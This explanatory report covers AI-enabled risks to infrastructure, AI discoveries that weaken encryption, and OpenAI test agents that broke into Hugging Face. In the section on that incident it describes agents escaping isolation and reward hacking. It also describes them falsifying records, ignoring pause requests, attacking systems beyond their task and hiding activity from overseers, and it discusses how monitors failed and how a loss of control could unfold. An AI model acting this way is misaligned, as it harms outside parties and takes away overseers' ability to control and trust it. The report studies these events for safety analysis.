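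Quick repair is the largest obstacle to mass harm from a cyberattack on the power grid. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within hours, largely by operating switches by hand. Hospitals and waterworks can often get through an outage of that length on backup generators. After a week or two fuel runs short, so the death toll depends more on how long the outage lasts than on how many homes initially lose power. An outage that long would probably require attackers to destroy equipment such as large transformers, which are often built to order and may take more than a year to replace. No attacker is known to have destroyed such equipment across a region.

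The steps also depend on one another. The device in the US water attacks is common in critical infrastructure, so an attacker who learns to manipulate it at one site already knows much of what is needed to attack the next. Unusual equipment gives a site some protection because an attacker has to study it separately, but AI would weaken that protection by making expertise easier to get.

An attacker would also have to want this result. Criminals who live on ransom payments gain little from wrecking a power transformer. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin that infrastructure attracts state-backed hackers because even small disruptions are highly visible. A government that can frighten people by triggering a boil-water notice has less reason to risk the retaliation that mass deaths would bring. This restraint is weakest during a war, when crippling an enemy's power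 supply may be the aim.

### Ten models and an imaginary attack

Research published in October 2026 bears on the second step, reaching and manipulating industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Frenos tested ten AI models on planning attacks against systems such as the software that monitors water treatment. The researchers gave each model an objective and information about potential targets, and the model had to plan the steps to reach the objective. They ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan.

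| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three highest-scoring models | About 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

If the 2,520 attempts were spread evenly, each model made about 250, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this wide. The reasons for the gaps are harder to judge, because Frenos did not name the models. A low score could mean that a model lacked the ability or that it refused to help, and the published percentages do not separate the two.

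Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can then recall it from an attacker's computer, whereas a company that offers a model only over the internet can close the attacker's account. The best open-weight model in the test succeeded in about a third of attempts, well below the leaders' 90%. Open-weight models currently trail the best closed ones by months.

The test measured only planning. Frenos gave the models information about the targets that a real attacker would have to collect, and no model had to carry out its plan on working equipment, which might behave unexpectedly. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that an attack on a waterworks would succeed. However, Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said that the researchers had guided the models with a fairly simple setup and that a better one might have raised their scores. Frenos also has a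 commercial interest in such findings, so it would be useful for a group without one to repeat the test.

### What automation changes for the attacker

Hacking used to require skilled people, who could work on only a few targets at a time. AI agents relax this limit. From 25 September 2026, a single hacker used agents to attack more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks, according to a Reuters investigation that Forlini summarises. The agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker spent about $5,000 on AI models and did no further work after starting the agents.

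Unlike the Swiss figures, this case includes the number of attempts. About one in twelve succeeded, and each attempt cost about $4, or about $50 per break-in. A person with time for only twelve sites could expect one success, but an agent's low success rate matters little when another attempt costs $4. However, an ordinary company website is usually much easier to reach than the controls of a power plant.

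Agents also work without rest. In October, one attacked the programming platform OpenCode for 48 hours straight, according to the platform's founder. Attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users, and some people lost as much as $1,700.

When a software maker discovers a flaw, it publishes a correction, called a patch, which each user has to install. Publishing the patch also reveals the flaw to attackers. An organisation is exposed from the moment attackers can exploit the flaw until it installs the patch, so faster attackers lengthen that period. The figures below are invented, and compare an attacker who needs ten days after publication to exploit the flaw with one who needs half a day.

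| Time the operator takes to install the patch | Days exposed to the slow attacker | Days exposed to the fast attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0.5 |
| 14 days | 4 | 13.5 |
| 365 days | 355 | 364.5 |

Faster attacks hurt the operator that takes two weeks the most, because they more than triple its exposure. The 24-hour deadline that the Swiss agency recommends would remove nearly all of that exposure. Faster attacks change almost nothing for the operator that takes a year, because it was already exposed for most of the year.

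Such slow operators have instead relied on few attackers understanding their equipment. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that hackers might once have had to obtain an industrial device or study its technical manuals before they could attack it. AI shortens that work, and it could make small utilities worth attacking if a hacker no longer has to spend weeks on each one.

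People disagree about how much skill an attacker still needs. The Italian agency believes that agents give even loosely organised attackers an effectiveness and scale that traditional methods could hardly match. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, based on material that attackers left behind, is more cautious and finds that an attacker's existing skill still has a large effect on what they achieve with AI. Novices created harmful programs with limited success, while advanced users produced sophisticated ones.

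Both may be right about different stages of an attack. Trying common passwords on a thousand websites takes little judgement, so an agent can supply most of what a beginner lacks, but damaging a turbine despite its safety devices takes much more. The most likely near-term result is therefore many more break-ins by people of modest skill, along with faster work by the groups that matter more for mass harm, the few that could already threaten physical equipment.

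### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same agents and have some advantages over intruders. They can inspect their own code and networks openly, whereas an intruder has to discover them from outside. They can test a product before selling it, and one patch can protect every customer who installs it. If agents find flaws easily, software makers could use them to remove many flaws before any attacker sees the product.

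Defenders have also used AI during attacks. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, without any person ordering it, Hugging Face first asked a closed model for help. The model's safeguards blocked the request, so the company turned to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Forlini recounts. The case shows that safeguards meant to stop attackers can also hinder their victims. Supporters of open models cite such cases to argue that these models help defenders more than attackers, though one case cannot establish that.

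The advantage in finding flaws helps an organisation much less if it cannot fix them. Industrial equipment often runs for decades, and an operator may have to interrupt an essential service to update it. Many operators are short of staff and money. Even looking for flaws is risky. Sabin notes that unexpected traffic or commands can disturb industrial systems, so a water company has to test its own pumps more gently than an attacker who wants to cause disruption.

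Politics has slowed repairs too. Under President Biden, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cybersecurity measures at water utilities, then withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo argues that attackers will always be faster, while defence depends on annual budgets and laws that take years to pass. The White House, AI companies and security organisations have since started programmes to lower the cost for operators. Money can pay for staff and new equipment, but operators would still find it hard to shut down a waterworks for an update.

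Instead of fixing old equipment, operators can make it harder to reach. The Italian agency advises them to update, separate or disconnect any exposed system that is not running the latest version, as quickly as possible. A pump controller with a ten-year-old flaw is much safer if it can't be reached from the internet. But separation can make remote monitoring harder, and small utilities often rely on it because they cannot afford to staff their sites. Separation also fails if someone later reconnects a device for convenience.

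For ordinary office software, then, defenders have a fair chance of keeping pace if they install patches within hours instead of weeks. Attackers currently have the advantage against old industrial equipment that is exposed to the internet. The Swiss 24-hour deadline applies only to internet-facing systems, and a water company that meets it can protect the slower-to-patch machines behind those systems while it works out how to replace the old machines.

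## Encryption: AI discoveries that weaken a shared protection

A discovery in mathematics can weaken every system that relies on the same method of encryption, whereas an intruder who breaks into a network exploits a flaw in that network. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Related methods produce digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. Both rely on problems that are easy to set but seem very hard to solve. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant, but no publicly known method lets today's computers recover them from their product in any practical amount of time. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, depends on this difficulty.

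Cryptographers trust these problems because experts have attacked them for decades without finding a practical solution, but nobody has proved that they are hard. A handful of such problems protect most web traffic, payments and software updates, because almost everyone uses the same few standards. In Chin's terms, the hazard is the discovery of a faster way to solve one of them. An internal model, which a company has built but not released, can make that discovery. Anyone who learns the method can then use it without the model, so the filters on public chatbots don't contain it.

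### A new attack on structured lattices

A large quantum computer, which would calculate with the quantum states of particles, could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main systems in use. No such machine exists yet, but organisations have begun switching to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has set standards for it, two of which rely on lattices. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

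A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers can write a hard lattice problem as a set of equations. A computer easily solves 500 exact linear equations with 500 unknowns, but if someone adds a small random error to each equation, no known method finds the unknowns in a practical amount of time. The two standards use equations with a repeating algebraic pattern, and cryptographers call lattices with such a pattern "structured". The pattern makes keys shorter and calculations faster, but it might also help an attacker.

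*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on results found by an internal research version of Claude. One paper describes a quantum attack that exploits the pattern, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shared the results with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers who serve in a personal capacity.

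CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as roughly n^(c log n) steps, where n is the size of each repeating block and c is a multiplier that grows with the number of blocks. For large n, this quasi-polynomial growth is far slower than exponential growth. The table compares the attack, using c = 20 and base-2 logarithms, with an older method that takes 2^n steps. Both the older method and the value of c are invented for illustration.

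| Block size n | Older method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^1,280 steps |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 steps | 2^2,000 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^2,880 steps |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 steps | 2^5,120 steps |

The new method works much better than older attacks on very large blocks but much worse on small ones. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more blocks, which raises the multiplier. The CIRG estimates that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the two standards. For scale, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Older attacks on these versions need vastly less computation but are still far from practical.

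The result still matters because cryptographers had believed that no such method existed. Just before the papers appeared, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that structured lattice problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, although the method was impractical. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a qualification Aaronson added after reading the released paper, that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce how fast the required computing resources grow with the number of blocks. The CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether it will ever work against the standards.

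Another AI result also threatens structured lattices. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is. The CIRG notes that researchers have since used the refutation to design attacks on these lattices that run on ordinary computers and require an amount of computation that grows slightly more slowly than exponentially.

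Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern, and some of its results strengthen the theoretical case for them. It also found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The CIRG counts these failed searches as meaningful evidence of security. They are stronger evidence than if the model had found nothing anywhere, because it had shown that it could find a new attack. But the strength of this evidence depends on how much effort went into the search, so the CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried and how hard they tried.

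### Moving to lattices anyway

NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch to them. The CIRG supports moving quickly to lattice-based systems, despite the new attack a model has just found on them, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources than that attack requires, so delay would prolong the greater danger.

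Organisations can also hedge. The CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. Martin reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare, typically in combination with an older algorithm. The CIRG also wants engineers to be able to replace a scheme quickly. *Cryptographic agility*, from Britain's NCSC (not the Swiss agency of the same name), makes a similar case, arguing that cryptography is developing faster than usual.

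Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users of the lattice standards to change nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to replace keys is more likely to expose data than the new attack.

### Weaknesses that the finders kept secret

In a more urgent warning on 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption already in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). One was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and protects its most sensitive networks. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the NSA urged operators of those networks to speed up their switch and to remove several methods the government had not approved, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies.

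At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, said that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work, and that criminals were unlikely to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods.

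Neither the companies nor the governments have named the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, infers from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on common elliptic curves that ordinary computers can run. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the guidance.

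Cryptographers call a scheme broken if an attack takes clearly fewer steps than the designers intended, even if nobody could carry it out. Breaking P-256 should take about 2^128 steps. An attack that needed 2^100 would count as a serious break, yet a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to finish it. Whitehouse's comment about criminals would fit either an attack that is very expensive but within a state's budget or one that is cheap but secret.

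A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, says that even without a published method, the announcement triggered a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve signatures. Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their move to stronger encryption.

### How long a secret has to last

An attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt it when a method becomes available. The NSA warns that adversaries are already doing this. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years an organisation needs to switch to new encryption, and z the years until someone can break the old kind. Some data will be exposed if x + y > z, a standard inequality often named after the cryptographer Michele Mosca.

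Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, the hospital needs 7 years to switch encryption, and the break comes in 12 years. Records sent today are safe because they stop being sensitive in year 10. Records sent in year 7, just before the hospital finishes switching, must stay secret until year 17. Anyone who copied them in transit can read them from year 12, so they are exposed for 5 years, the amount by which 10 plus 7 exceeds 12.

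The next table keeps the 10 years of secrecy and changes the other two numbers.

| Years until the break | Years needed to switch | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 5 years |
| 12 | 2 | None |
| 8 | 7 | 9 years |
| 8 | 2 | 4 years |

A discovery that lets attackers break the encryption four years sooner adds four years of exposure. Even an immediate switch to new encryption would then leave two years of exposure, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy that an attacker already holds. In practice, z, the time until the encryption can be broken, is a guess. Estimates have rested mainly on how fast engineers can build quantum computers, but an attack that works on ordinary computers would not need one. NIST now says that re-evaluating such projections is urgent.

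Signatures are different because an attacker usually gains little by forging one that nobody relies on any more. The main danger is that the break comes before the switch is complete (y > z). Ryan finds that fewer systems have adopted the new signature standards than ML-KEM, so the 70% figure for browser traffic is little evidence that software updates are safe from forgery. Some devices also check signatures with keys built into their hardware, so the owner may have to replace the hardware.

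Official timetables still run for years. An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, until 2031 for signatures and until 2035 to finish the switch. Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse said the deadlines "aren't optional". *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) described NIST's approach in October. Six weeks later, Soghoian reports, NIST promised a more aggressive timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, but few waterworks or hospitals could move that fast.

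### The chance of a silent finder

There are good reasons for calm. No post-quantum standard is broken, a replacement for the older systems exists, and the companies told the US government about the weaknesses before any known attack. Anthropic had disclosed its attack on HAWK in a similar way. HAWK is a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard but that no deployed system used. According to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company gave the attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026 and published it in July.

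HAWK also shows that the first team to find a weakness may not be the only one. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. Finding such results may not even require an internal model. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) presents a fast quantum method for a problem related to lattices, and its author credits the main result to a conversation with ChatGPT. The method does not break standard lattice encryption, because it needs far more quantum data than the known way of converting the encryption into this problem provides.

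A government that found a practical attack would have strong reasons to keep it secret. Unlike breaking into a network, decrypting recorded traffic leaves no trace on the victim's computers, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that nobody has the method. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information could answer.

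Someone who found a weakness in encryption and kept it secret would probably use it to spy, which could do great damage without killing anyone. Larger-scale harm would more likely come from forged digital signatures. An attacker who could forge a major software maker's signature might send a destructive update to millions of machines, but would also have to get the update onto the maker's servers or intercept connections to them. Nobody has reported such an attack using an AI discovery.

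The NSA is considering limits on the research itself. Reuters reports, citing two anonymous sources, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency's proposals include security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended the government's right to decide such matters. Soghoian thinks stopping the research is unwise and doubts it would work. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

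A pause by the American companies is unlikely to give everyone enough time to replace their encryption before someone else finds the weaknesses. Large organisations need years to switch, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the leaders. A pause would give them enough time if rivals were a decade behind. It could also delay the next warning.

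## Loss of control: OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had ordered them to do so, whereas people chose to use AI agents as weapons in the Swiss attacks. The incident raised fears of loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and regaining control is difficult or impossible. This kind of harm doesn't need an attacker with a motive, because it can begin with misalignment, when a system pursues something other than what its developer or user intended.

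### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit one particular flaw in a practice program and retrieve a hidden string of characters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company runs such tests to find out what a model can do, so it had reduced the usual safeguards. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but the isolation failed.

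The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

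The agents divided the work among themselves. One assigned hundreds of tasks, and others recruited volunteers for experiments or reserved shared equipment. They also interfered with each other's work, and some ignored requests to pause.

The agents did limited damage. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, in OpenAI's own systems. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach (2026) counts about 17,600 recovered agent actions but reports no unauthorised change to the software that Hugging Face supplies to its users. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data.

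### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's staff saw signs of the behaviour several times before the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI, Sabin, Wijk and colleagues, and Fortune (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents during training |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access |
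| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic crashes an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 7 July | OpenAI approves a restart of the tests |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
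| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and says so publicly |

OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had entered Hugging Face, which had shut them out a week earlier. The managers who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen it in May. More alarms would not have helped much if each had gone to people who lacked the other information.

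In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response"; in its shorter summary, it writes "should have". The company had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not turned it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The version available at the time might not have done as well, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring, partly by using what it learned from the incident.

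### How training rewarded forbidden means

OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. If the program checks only the result, it also rewards forbidden shortcuts. OpenAI cites an old example in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

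The company found a more serious example in its own training records. An agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them. Training sometimes rewarded this behavior, which may have made the model more likely to repeat it.

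Impossible tasks made the problem worse. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, honest work and giving up both score 0 on an impossible task, so a forbidden method with a 2% chance of passing has the best expected score, 0.02. If a truthful report that the task is impossible scored 0.2, cheating would have a higher expected score only if its chance of passing were above 20%. OpenAI now rewards models in training for stopping safely or identifying a broken task.

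The agents did not need the attack to pass the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct strings without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each string. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the strings they already had.

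Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, although much of the early coverage described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn about the scoring and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail, and the two aims often overlapped.

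OpenAI also trains some models to work in teams, and believes this habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it had received permission.

### Cheating or seeking power

An AI seeking power for its own ends would try to gain access and resources whatever its task. A reward-hacking AI might steal the same passwords, but only because they could help it pass a test. The two are hard to tell apart during a theft, so the useful evidence is when an agent stops, whom it tries to deceive, and what it does when it has no score to gain.

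Most of what Wijk and colleagues found points to cheating. At least 20% of the agents they studied showed interest in falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents were trying to fool the scoring program. Reasoning about hiding from people was rare and weak. The agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no link between the company's systems and the test.

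Some agents also agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts, because the results might help other agents. This is odd behaviour for a system focused on its own survival, and it doesn't fit simple reward hacking, since an agent gains no score by failing. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access for the group. They were seeking a kind of power, apparently to achieve a shared goal of beating the test.

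Experiments could separate the explanations better than old transcripts can. Researchers could give the same model tasks it can solve, or no score at all, and see whether it still collects passwords. They could leave stolen access available after a task ends, or test whether the model resists shutdown or tries to copy itself to other computers. Wijk and colleagues could not run these tests because they had no access to the internal model. OpenAI told them that its researchers had no access either, because the company had quarantined the model.

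### A security failure, or something more

One reading is that OpenAI made an avoidable security mistake. It asked models to hack, removed some of their restraints, gave them unsolvable tasks and left its monitors off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions experts who suspect that the company botched the test environment. A later OpenAI experiment supports this reading, because giving a model the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

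Nobody asked for this behaviour. The instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one practice program, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. A few refused to take part, but over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack soon joined in. Only three to six of the roughly 1,300 transcripts showed an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents alerted one. The unauthorised communication had begun in training in May, before the tests that led to the attack.

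CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The two readings are compatible, because misalignment led the agents to try to get out and poor security let them succeed. The hundredfold reduction helps ordinary ChatGPT users, but it gives less protection to a company running tens of thousands of agents at once, because a single agent can pass its discovery to all the others.

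### Six days of investigation and later disclosures

The three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The company limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the start of the behaviour in training and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded its safeguards and its response from the investigation, and could remove confidential information from the published findings. The investigators took no payment and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

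The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. They found errors in its work, suspected that it described the agents too charitably and could not rule out that it had lied. The broad numbers are probably sound, because the investigators could trace well over 95% of a sample of messages to transcripts they held, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

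In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that OpenAI chose both the investigators and what they could see. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data each time. But their understanding changed greatly when they received the fullest set, which suggests a longer investigation might have changed it again.

In September, Fortune (2026) reported another case that OpenAI had not disclosed, in which its agents had used a German wiki as a message board. The researchers who found the activity inferred that OpenAI had known about it, because it stopped abruptly after visitors with apparent links to the company came to the site. In a statement published in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question and now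 needed standards for disclosing such incidents.

By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In some cases its agents had bypassed access controls or used exposed passwords, and in others they had only posted unwanted text. The company also found 53 instances in which agents had uploaded users' images to image-hosting sites at unlisted addresses. The agents had also interacted with several government sites, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

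OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident the most severe case it has found, but it is still working backwards through its records month by month. Meta and Anthropic have said that their models also hacked real systems during tests before release. Nobody can yet say how common this behaviour is, because the companies decide where to look and what to publish.

### Degrees of loss of control

Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which fits these events. The International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition appeared before the incident, has used a narrower definition that requires "no clear path to regaining control", but OpenAI had such a path once it knew what was happening.

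Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose three degrees of loss of control instead. They rank events by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the AI and the harm it has set off).

| Degree | Description |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain, and below about $1.4 billion in losses |
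| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible |
| Strict loss of control | Total and permanent, such as human extinction |

The $1.4 billion figure comes from a 2011 US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. The Hugging Face incident was a deviation because the known damage is far below that sum and the agents lost their access when people revoked it. Even the mildest of the 12 concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues found in the literature would cost about $30 billion.

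Their method uses the same figure, economic loss, to estimate both severity and persistence, so an event that costs little automatically looks easy to stop. The agents' behaviour cost little but went on for more than two months, mostly because people did not recognise it. A separate measure of persistence, such as the time until someone stops the behaviour, would have ranked the incident higher.

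Stix and colleagues are more concerned with what they call a "state of vulnerability". Society enters it when advanced AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause loss of control. Harm follows only once a catalyst appears, which may be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They expect competition to push companies and governments into this state by giving AI more access to important systems. They think society would then be highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever.

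The argument depends on how the chance of a serious catalyst changes over time. If it were 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If it started at 1% and halved each year, the chance of ever having one would stay below 2%. Stix and colleagues do not estimate these chances. They doubt that anyone can rule out malfunctions in advance, but safeguards might still make them rare enough.

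They recommend giving each AI system only the tools and permissions its task requires. That would reduce the harm from many failures, but the agents at OpenAI obtained access that nobody had given them. To know whether it is in a state of vulnerability, a company therefore has to test what its systems could obtain, as well as list what they are allowed to use.

### From a deviation to a catastrophe

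To cause a catastrophe, agents like these would need lasting independence, which would require a copy of their model on machines that the developer could not switch off. These agents never had that independence. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and each had a limited budget. Early on 12 July many stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them, and the attack lost its main coordinators. Still, the project continued after some of the agents stopped. Those near the end of their budgets left notes for others, and a later group found the board again after 13 July.

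An independent AI system would also need resources. The agents got theirs without paying, by pooling the computing power of separate test runs and, on 19 July, gaining administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, a group of linked computers. The hacker who attacked more than 1,200 websites that autumn spent only about $5,000 on AI models, so an independent system might not need much money to do damage. Running a large model for months on rented machines would cost far more, and the owners of those machines could notice and cut it off.

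The third requirement is irreversible harm. Hugging Face could replace its passwords and rebuild its servers, although it cannot recall data that someone has copied. Destroying power equipment across a region or releasing a dangerous virus would be much harder to reverse, but both involve obstacles the agents never faced. An agent trying only to pass a test also has no obvious reason to attempt either.

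Agents could still do serious harm by accident. On 4 July the agents crashed an OpenAI service by using it too heavily. A similar crash at a hospital or an electricity company could injure people, and staff could not be sure of stopping it until they found the cause.

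## Automated AI research: when models do the work that improves models

AI companies can use a new model internally long before they sell it, or without ever selling it. One use is AI research, where the model writes the code for an experiment, runs it and analyses the result. Researchers use what they learn to build the next model, which then does the same work better. In the complete version of this loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, models would also choose what to study and would need no human help.

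No company is known to have fully automated the work of improving its models. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", early hints that such contributions might come soon. For now, AI mostly helps people work faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that one researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

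### How faster research could do harm

Faster research is a risk factor rather than a direct cause of deaths. It leaves less time to deal with whatever the new models can do. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old pace during METR's 11 weeks there, the models advanced as much in that time as they previously would have in 22 weeks. Some defences, such as replacing encryption, take years, and a laboratory that works twice as fast may find the next weakness in half the time.

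One developer could also pull far ahead of the rest. Suppose two companies are six months apart and the leader doubles its pace. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old rate and the follower has made one, so the gap has grown from six months to 18. A small group with sole access to the leader's models might use them to seize power. But rivals can automate their own research and copy methods that become public, so the gap may grow more slowly.

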